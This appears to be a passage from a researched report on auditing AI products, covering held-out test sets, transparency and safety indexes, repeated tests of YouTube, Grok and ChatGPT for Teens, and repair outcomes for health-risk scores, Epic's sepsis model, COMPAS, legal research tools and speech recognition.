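An auditor can measure how narrow a repair is by withholding some of the questions from the start. Suppose the consumer group that tested Alder's chatbot had written 1,000 refund questions in Polish, then tested and published a random half. A year later, it asks all 1,000. The chatbot gets 10 percent of the published questions wrong and 18 percent of the unpublished ones, compared with 25 percent in the first audit. Because the split was random, the two halves should be about equally hard, which Qiu and colleagues could not assume of their portraits and police photographs. So roughly 7 of the 15 points of improvement on the published questions carried over to the unpublished ones.

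The unpublished half has to stay off Alder's servers until the re-audit, because a vendor can record everything that customers send it. NIST avoids this by having developers submit their algorithms and running them on photographs it never releases. The Federation of American Scientists considers it especially unlikely that anyone has fitted an algorithm to those photographs. Raji and colleagues expected their celebrity benchmark to become useless, because any vendor could find the pictures online and train on them.

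New questions about refunds would not show whether Alder had improved its Polish answers about deliveries or its Hungarian answers about refunds. The group also needs unpublished first-round results for some of these other topics and languages, which *Saving Face* lacked for age estimation. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false matches across 50 combinations of five regions, five age bands and two sexes, while Gender Shades had four combinations. Even 50 combinations leave some people out. Raji and colleagues cite an Uber face check that locked transgender drivers out of their accounts, a failure that no benchmark with only the labels "male" and "female" was designed to find.

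All this makes a re-audit more expensive, and vendors can add to the cost. After the 2018 re-audit named Kairos, the company put its face software behind what Raji and colleagues call an expensive paywall. Corporate customers could still use the software, but an auditor would have had to pay to test it on new photographs and see whether it had improved.

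## Do promised changes last?

Even a fix that works beyond the published test can disappear once auditors and journalists have moved on. A product can score worse on a later test for several reasons. The vendor may remove the fix, for example by switching off a filter that annoyed customers (fading). It may replace the model with one that happens to lack the fix (drift). Or the product may be as good as before, but the auditor has made the test harder (a moved standard). Of these, only fading requires the vendor to break its promise deliberately.

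Telling these apart takes at least three measurements: one before the fix, one after it, and another later. Few auditors return that often. The longest records come from two scorecards that grade AI companies' conduct and a handful of repeated product tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. A company gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information, such as the size of its training data or how it enforces its rules for users. A higher score means that a company has published more, not that it has fixed a problem. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just over 40 in December 2025. By these figures, companies disclosed more after public criticism, but within 19 months they were disclosing less again.

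The method changed each time, however. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on what they had already published and let them contest the scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include information they had not released before. Fourteen companies submitted reports, releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This raised the average score by 14.2 points, about two thirds of the total rise. Some of the new information was valuable, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Other points took little effort to earn, as when companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

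*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then rewrote the test, keeping only 9 indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier because a company could earn a point by stating that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it.

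Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged under 22 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell to 30 percent, from 74 percent the year before. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six companies they scored.

The table shows the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024.

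| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

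These nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, while the overall average fell by 17. So most of the overall decline comes from the change in who was on the list. The newcomers scored badly, and some high scorers had left, including the 2024 leader, which scored 85.

The six companies scored in every edition averaged 36 in the first, 54 in the second and 43 in the third. They lost more than half of what they had gained, but the stricter indicators must account for part of that loss. IBM and Writer improved under the same indicators, so a lower score wasn't inevitable.

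### What Meta and Mistral withdrew

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is the better evidence that a company really did disclose less, because Meta wrote its own report both times. In 2024 it disclosed using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its flagship model, Llama 2. For Llama 4 it disclosed the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not how many chips it used. Meta had also described the behaviours Llama 2 should avoid in a technical report, but it published no technical report or similar description for Llama 4.

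Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. Its flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, which the company kept closed. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for information on data, computing and other inputs. But the researchers had to write its 2025 report from public sources, so they couldn't include facts that only the company knew. The reports they wrote scored about half as much as those written by companies.

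Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is smaller here, where the author of the report shouldn't matter, but it remains, which supports both explanations.

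Both companies lost points without needing to retract anything. Meta's disclosures about Llama 2 remained true and public when Llama 4 came out, but the company didn't give the same information about the new model. This is closer to drift than to fading. A disclosure made for one edition of an index doesn't commit a company to repeat it for the next model.

No one knows how many of Meta's 29 lost points come from the new indicators. Wan and colleagues compare disclosures on the nine unchanged indicators using examples rather than a score, and nine would be few for a precise estimate. A better method would be to score each company's 2024 report against the 2025 indicators. If, hypothetically, Meta's 2024 report earned 45 points on the 2025 indicators, 15 of the lost points would come from the harder test and 14 from what Meta had stopped disclosing. This method needs no cooperation from the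 companies, but it would miss anything a company could have disclosed in 2024 if asked.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gave them public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six, with an A worth 4.0 and a C worth 2.0.

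| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

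Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI appears to have dropped to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute still calls it a C+ in its text. The institute also changed the test slightly, adding one indicator on major safety incidents and one on military use to the 35 it kept from the previous edition, and one expert on the panel was new. The added indicators may have hurt xAI, which failed the area they belong to.

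The institute's aims affect what it counts as good conduct. It assesses companies on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence and whether they answered its own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several panel members share its concerns. A reader who thinks those risks are remote could reasonably weigh the evidence differently.

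Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models openly and let customers add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. And several companies that release their models openly have scored well on transparency.

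Some policies improved after the winter edition. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the growing number of companies that answer it. But xAI stopped answering in 2026. The institute notes that compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, which would give companies a reason to expand their frameworks even if nobody graded them.

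### Weaker pledges to pause

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but in the third version of its policy it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards. According to the institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitment, and Meta has also retreated.

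The companies rewrote their own promises, which is the plainest form of fading. Anyone can compare the old and new texts, so this finding depends much less on the institute's judgement than the grades do. But it is weak evidence about audits, because the companies had not made these pledges to fix a fault an auditor had found.

The companies defend the change by arguing that if one developer stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. One reviewer replied that if every company's safeguards depend on its rivals', each can cite the others as a reason to relax its own. Both arguments can be right, and together they suggest that a voluntary pledge is least reliable when keeping it would make a company fall behind its competitors. By contrast, Meta's ad delivery system was under court supervision, and it kept meeting its targets even as they rose.

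In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other leading companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The institute objects that neither has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended. Without those details, an outsider could not tell later whether a company had broken its word.

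### YouTube's misinformation recommendations

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues tested YouTube itself, rather than company documents, after it had pledged to limit misinformation. They repeated much of another team's mid-2019 audit, using the same five topics: vaccines, the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, the flat earth and "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft spray dangerous chemicals).

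In March 2021, automated accounts watched up to 40 videos promoting one of these theories and recorded what YouTube then recommended. They also ran searches along the way. The researchers gave each recorded video 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. For recommendations they took the plain average. For searches they gave higher results more weight:

search score = sum of (video's value × its weight) ÷ sum of the weights

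In a list of ten results, the top one has a weight of 10 and the bottom one a weight of 1. A page of only debunking videos scores −1.

The researchers expected an improvement but found almost no overall change. The average score went from −0.46 to −0.42 for search and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations. Both were slightly worse, but the differences were well within what chance could produce. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), a longer analysis led by Ivan Srba, also found no significant improvement overall.

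The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Recommendations about the moon landing improved, from −0.08 to −0.32, while those about vaccines worsened, from −0.28 to about zero. Among the vaccine recommendations, the share of debunking videos fell from 29 to 9 percent and the share promoting the theory rose from 1 to 8 percent. The change in vaccine searches is less alarming because neutral videos replaced most of the lost debunking ones.

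YouTube's algorithm may not have caused any of the changes between the two audits. In that time, people uploaded many new videos about vaccines because of the pandemic, one busy channel posted more about the flat earth, and searches for "chemtrails" began to return a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Tomlein and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that a platform makes from changes in what people upload. An auditor can tell them apart only by checking whether the same old videos have moved up or down.

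Chance also affects the comparison. In a trial, accounts with identical settings shared only about 70 percent of their recommendations, so the researchers ran each topic ten times. The 2019 team ran each setup only once, which makes the baseline noisier than the follow-up.

The two audits cast doubt on whether YouTube's pledge had much effect by March 2021. They can't show that an improvement was lost, because nobody had used this test to establish that YouTube improved in the first place. YouTube may have improved in 2020 and then worsened, or it may never have improved.

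### Grok's image safeguards

The same problem is worse for Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X. On 27 January, Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates technology for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers and found weak safeguards and frequent sexual and violent material. Authorities were already investigating the spread of explicit images Grok had made of women and children. In its July edition, the Future of Life Institute also criticised xAI over sexual images of minors and the use of Grok to undress people in photographs.

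Both are serious findings about Grok, but neither comes from a repeat test of its image restrictions. Testers cannot lawfully try to produce sexual images of children, so a repeat test would have to use photographs of consenting adults. They would also need to test Grok everywhere it is available, since a restriction on X may not apply elsewhere.

### ChatGPT for teenagers

Common Sense Media has tested ChatGPT repeatedly, which provides a much better record. It initially rated the chatbot a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents whose children discussed suicide or self-harm. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) credited the company with "meaningful progress" but rated ChatGPT a "high risk". The alerts often arrived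 more than 24 hours late, and the chatbot kept conversations going by ending its answers with questions.

The rating got worse even though the organisation itself said the product had improved. Most likely, the organisation had raised its standard, perhaps because the testers had learned more about long conversations and emotional support. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT and three rivals still failed to recognise many mental health conditions, although they had recently improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide.

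On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that it applies to accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. It promised stronger protections, more alerts and a ChatGPT that acts less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, published its questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* before testing the product, which made it harder to choose convenient criteria afterwards.

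The institute also happened to have just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), published on 7 October, it ran the same prompts again after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The table shows what percentage of the answers to those prompts had each feature.

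| Feature of the answer | Before launch, July–August 2026 | After launch, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| Suggested a specific medical or mental health professional | 68 | 58 |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77 | 74 |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |
| Ended on a question | 28 | 2 |

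ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, as the institute stressed, but the earlier version missed nearly as many, and a 3-point difference on 201 prompts could easily be chance. The 10-point fall in the share of answers that included a hotline is probably real, but the change varied widely by topic. The share fell from 63 to 3 percent in answers about depression and rose from 4 to 58 percent in answers about drugs and alcohol.

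In the last row of the table, a vendor fixed one complaint and drew another. In 2025 Common Sense Media criticised the questions that kept teenagers chatting. By September 2026 those questions were nearly gone, but so were questions such as whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain, and the institute criticised their absence. The two criticisms are compatible because the first is about questions that prolong a chat and the second is about questions that check for danger. But an auditor who only counted questions would have recorded either a success or a failure, depending on which year's criticism they applied.

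Alerts may have become faster. The testers received two before the launch, one three hours after the first disclosure of a crisis and the other three days after. They received two more after the launch, both within an hour of the relevant conversation. Four alerts are too few to establish a trend, though. In a separate test, the testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent got an alert.

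OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help pages. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the test is still valid. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed the wider findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

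In the tests, OpenAI also failed to keep its January 2026 promise to estimate users' ages and automatically move children to the teenage version. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but OpenAI never switched the accounts.

The overall rating fell to "unacceptable risk", the lowest available. Part of that fall again came from a change in the standard. The institute had merged two assessments it used to publish separately, and ChatGPT's rating for mental health support had already been "unacceptable" in November 2025.

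The institute also acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the new teenage settings from that of any change in the underlying model between July and September. As in the repeated accuracy tests of chatbots, a new model could explain much of the difference. Testing adult accounts with the same 201 prompts in both periods would have shown whether hotlines had become rarer in responses to adults too.

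### Records that would identify the cause

Auditors could diagnose most of these cases if they kept the original test and could still use the repaired version of the product. Suppose Alder's chatbot, whose error rate in Polish fell from 25 to 10 percent after the consumer group's audit, gets 22 percent wrong in a third audit a year later. The group had written harder questions for that audit, so it now tests both the current chatbot and the previous year's repaired version on the original questions.

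| Explanation | Error of the current chatbot on the original questions | Error of the repaired version on the original questions | Alder's change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved standard | 10 percent | 10 percent | No relevant change |
| Drift | 22 percent | 10 percent | New model, same instructions and filters |
| Fading | 22 percent | 10 percent | Same model, but Alder removed its instructions for Polish |

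Drift and fading produce the same test results, so telling them apart requires the log, which needs a dated entry for every change to the model, its standing instructions and its filters. If the repaired version now also gets 22 percent wrong, the cause probably lies outside the product, as with the new videos on YouTube. For example, Alder's chatbot might be reading refund pages that are now out of date.

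The group should also record the date, the model version, the full text of each answer, the country and type of account, and the marking rule. How long each account had been linked to a parent turned out to matter for ChatGPT's alerts, and nobody outside OpenAI knew to control for it. If the answers are saved, a later auditor can mark them by the new rule and see whether the standard has changed, even if the old product is gone.

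Vendors publish only part of what an auditor needs to check whether a change has lasted. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies had a public change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no policy for numbering and retiring versions. Amazon had disclosed one in 2024. Vendors also retire old models quickly, so an auditor who waits for a suspicious result may no longer be able to test the old model for comparison. It is safer to rerun the original test whenever a vendor releases a new model, while customers can still use both versions.

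## Which conditions went with repair: medicine, law, courts and speech

Microsoft repaired its face classifier without a court order, while Meta evened out the delivery of housing ads only under a settlement. Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to explain such differences by comparing many audits. This section looks more closely at the conditions they point to, using five cases from medicine, criminal courts, legal research and speech recognition.

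### What a review of 341 audits found

Birhane and colleagues took their 341 academic audits mostly from computing conference proceedings. They also reviewed prominent work by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. In each case they looked for changes to the product, the organisation or the rules around it that followed directly from the audit. They defined such changes broadly, counting fines, new policies and even press coverage of a neglected harm. They relied on the audit reports and related news stories, and did not retest the products.

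Their finding that only a subset of audits led to accountability is a qualitative judgement, not a success rate. They rated journalism the most effective field, citing examples such as reporting that helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm favouring rich, urban patients. Campaigners often won in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, obtained an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Academics more often treated publication as the goal. Some form of the word "bias" appears in 32.5 percent of the abstracts of academic product audits, but "accountability" in only 14 percent.

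Effective audits tended to name a specific target and the changes it should make. Companies can more easily act on a precise demand, and campaigners then know what to ask of lawmakers. It also helped when auditors worked with the people the system affected and took the results to someone with power over the vendor. Birhane's team thinks these choices matter more than the details of the measurement or whether the audit comes before or after a product's release.

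The comparison between journalists and academics is weaker than it looks. The reviewers picked ProPublica and The Markup because they were prominent, and a newsroom becomes prominent partly by getting results. For the academic sample, they left out general journals such as *Science* and *PNAS*, which published two of the best-known audits, one of a health-risk score and one of speech recognition. The review therefore compares some of the most successful journalism with a much more ordinary sample of academic work.

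### A health score that measured spending

American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the scores, the underlying data and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They got this unusual access through one of the product's customers.

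The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

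Finding the cause also suggested a fairly simple repair, because the vendor could keep most of its data and predict something else. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a mix of cost and chronic illness, and it reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

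The company was less forthcoming in public. The product was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth as welcoming the "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not address the bias. UnitedHealth added that hospitals should also rely on doctors' knowledge of their patients. Doctors at this hospital could recommend patients with lower scores, but still only 18.2 percent of the people in the program were Black, so the doctors' judgement seems to have corrected little of the bias.

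On 25 October, New York's insurance and health regulators sent UnitedHealth a letter telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory "or to cease using Impact Pro", Government Technology reported. The vendor had already begun cooperating, so the letter can't have prompted that. It may have affected what the company did next, but the improved version was a joint experiment. Only a re-audit of Impact Pro as hospitals run it could show whether their patients benefited.

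### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level they chose, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had only a 12 percent chance of having sepsis.

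Researchers summarise the performance of such models with the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Michigan measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Other hospitals' results were closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got 0.65.

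Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low alert threshold, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases but not the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, so the objection does not affect the main result.

The definition of sepsis mattered more. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical use. A model can do well by that definition if it picks up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. In a later evaluation, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model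 did no better than chance on data from before any test or treatment, which suggests that it had been picking up such signs.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different type of model, which each hospital could train on its own patients, and it adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. These changes address the auditors' main criticisms, but the audit did not start the work. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Customers may have had some influence by then, since the University of Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020 after staff complained that there were too many (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*).

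The re-audit is one of the best done on any AI product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, so changes in the patients or in the definition of sepsis can't explain the difference in performance. The team included Singh and the 2021 study's first author.

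| Test | Version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own, three sites | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |

The new version did better at all four. But staff saw only the new version's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used such orders to decide who had sepsis, so the alerts may have made some of the new version's predictions count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing anyone the scores. They found an AUROC of 0.89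 under the Sepsis-3 definition, and a range of 0.85 to 0.94 across definitions.

False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, up from 7 to 14 percent with the old version. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

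In August 2025, about three years after Epic released version 2, fewer than half of the health-care organisations using the model had upgraded: 95 used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. Buolamwini had asked Amazon for the equivalent figure, the number of customers who had switched to its improved software. Upgrading takes work, since a hospital may have to match its records to the model's inputs and train it on data from past patients.

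### COMPAS and two definitions of fairness

COMPAS is software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

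The vendor, Northpointe, objected before publication and later issued a long rebuttal. It argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and by that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both calculations were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they are connected:

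false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × d

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and d is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. Suppose that v and d are both 60 percent in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The software flags 30 of them and 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40 percent. In the second group, 20 people reoffend. The software flags 12 of them and 8 of the 80 who do not, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The software flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of flagged people reoffend, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

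Police arrested Black defendants in Broward County for new offences more often than white ones, so no adjustment could have satisfied both sides completely. Northpointe could have accepted less consistent scores in exchange for more equal false alarms, but whether it should have is a question of justice that better engineering can't settle. Obermeyer's team had an easier argument because the health score failed at its stated purpose of finding patients with complex needs.

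Wisconsin's Supreme Court responded in July 2016, but it did not require a repair. It let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing, provided that the report carried written warnings about the tool's limits, including the concerns about race. The audit had a larger effect on other researchers. Birhane and colleagues say that it set the precedent for algorithmic auditing, which makes it one of the most influential audits ever published, even though it led to no known repair of the product.

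### Legal research tools and the added test

In May 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools that answer lawyers' questions by searching legal databases. Vendors had advertised such tools as a way to stop AI from inventing cases. The researchers asked about 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated about 17 percent of the time. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated 43 percent of the time.

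Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers should have tested Westlaw, where lawyers research case law, instead of Practical Law, which offers practical guidance. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to Westlaw's AI tool. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they added the tool to the study within days. The Westlaw tool hallucinated 33 percent of the time, about twice as often as the Practical Law tool.

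Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90 percent. That figure and Stanford's could both be right, because the Stanford questions included deliberate traps, such as false assumptions about the law, while Thomson Reuters said it had tested questions typical of its customers. LexisNexis had promised that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. It could keep that promise and still do badly on the Stanford measure, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence before it.

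The dispute improved the audit by giving the researchers access to a product they had been unable to test. But the added test was a first measurement of another tool, so it can't show whether either vendor repaired anything. The results are also two and a half years old, which makes them weak evidence of how these tools perform now.

### Speech recognition for Black speakers

A 2020 audit led by Allison Koenecke tested speech recognition from five vendors, which *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) lists as Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The audit measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The average rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

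Like Gender Shades, this audit named large rivals together and used a measure that the industry already accepted. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested four of the five vendors on recordings from Washington State. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| System | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama |
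|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 26 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 23 | 21 |

The average gap between Black and white speakers was 5 points, compared with 16 in 2020. This does not establish a repair, because the 2020 audit used recorded interviews, while the speakers in Washington read single words in the phrase "write ___ today". Scott and colleagues warn that word lists may understate the errors in ordinary conversation. They also had only four speakers from each group, so one unusual voice could change a result a lot. The paper appeared in October 2025, but its tests date from 2022 and do not describe current products.

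The results show why auditors should add groups to a follow-up. IBM's error rates for Black and white speakers did not differ, but its error rate for Mexican Americans was 35 percent. A re-audit limited to the two groups from 2020 would have found no disparity.

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers and states that speech systems continue to perform worse for speakers of African American English. Its introduction supports this with studies from 2020 and 2021, and the review includes no new tests. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

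Fixing these speech recognition errors would probably take more effort than changing what a health score predicts. Scott's team traced many errors to vowels, as when a system wrote "cot" for "caught", and blamed training data with too few accents. Vendors would need recordings from many more speakers and regions. Running the 2020 interviews through today's products would give a direct comparison with the original error rates.

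### The cases side by side

The table compares these five cases with the main earlier ones. The entries are judgement calls, and "partly" means that a condition held only some of the time or for only some of the people involved. A fix counts as "cheap" if the vendor could make it without losing much revenue or collecting a lot of new data.

| Case | What followed | Rivals named together | Agreed measure | Cheap known fix | Buyers able to switch | Regulator or court involved | Notice before publication | Re-audit |
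|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades: Microsoft, IBM, Megvii | Repair | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gender Shades follow-up: Amazon | Dispute, later repair | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Not known | Yes |
| Facebook housing ads | Repair under a settlement | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Not known | Yes |
| Twitter's photo crop | Withdrawal | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | By Twitter |
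| HireVue's facial analysis | Withdrawal | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not known | No |
| Health-risk score | Joint prototype | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Prototype only |
| Epic's sepsis model | Repair, with slow uptake | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Not known | Yes |
| COMPAS | Dispute, court warnings | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal research tools | Dispute, added test | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Not known | No |
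| Speech recognition | Not known | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not known | Different test |

Outsiders confirmed a repair in four rows of the table: the first Gender Shades audit, Amazon, Facebook's housing ads and Epic. All four necessarily had a re-audit, because an outsider can't confirm a repair without one. For the same reason, the speech vendors may have fixed their products even though the table shows no confirmed repair.

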